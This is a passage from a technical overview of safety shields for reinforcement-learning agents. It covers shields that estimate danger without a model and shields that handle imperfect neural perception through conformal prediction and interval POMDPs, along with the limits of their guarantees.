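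Other shields learn to estimate danger directly, without a model. *ProSh* (2025) has formal guarantees that depend on the accuracy of this estimate, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. *RECREG* (2026) offers a version whose estimate provably converges with sufficient training, but this alone does not make estimates from early in training safe.

### Shields for learned perception

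A shield also needs the agent's current state, and a neural network that estimates it from camera images will sometimes be wrong. Scarbro and colleagues have the network output a set of possible states, using conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes the set contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set. In the grid with slips, cell (4,2) permits only west and cell (5,4) permits only north, so if the set contains both cells, the shield allows no action.

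The 95% applies to images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data. But the shield changes which states the agent visits, and the network may be less accurate in those states. Scarbro and colleagues therefore present a guarantee for each permitted action as a goal, and prove their limit for whole runs only under perfect perception. In tests on a simulated aircraft taxiing system, the agent was still less likely to reach unsafe states with their shield than with shields that assumed perfect perception.

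Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state. How often the network misreads cell (4,2) does not depend on how often the agent goes there. They compute a confidence interval for each error rate from labelled images, and their shield tracks every probability distribution over states that fits the intervals and the observations so far. The shield allows an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under all of these distributions.

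The resulting guarantee limits the probability of leaving the safe states over a finite number of steps, and it holds only with high confidence because the intervals come from finite data. It also requires that the dynamics are known and that error rates stay within the intervals, but a change in lighting could push the error rates outside them. The version with this guarantee was too slow for the largest models tested. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger models, but it does not have the same guarantee.
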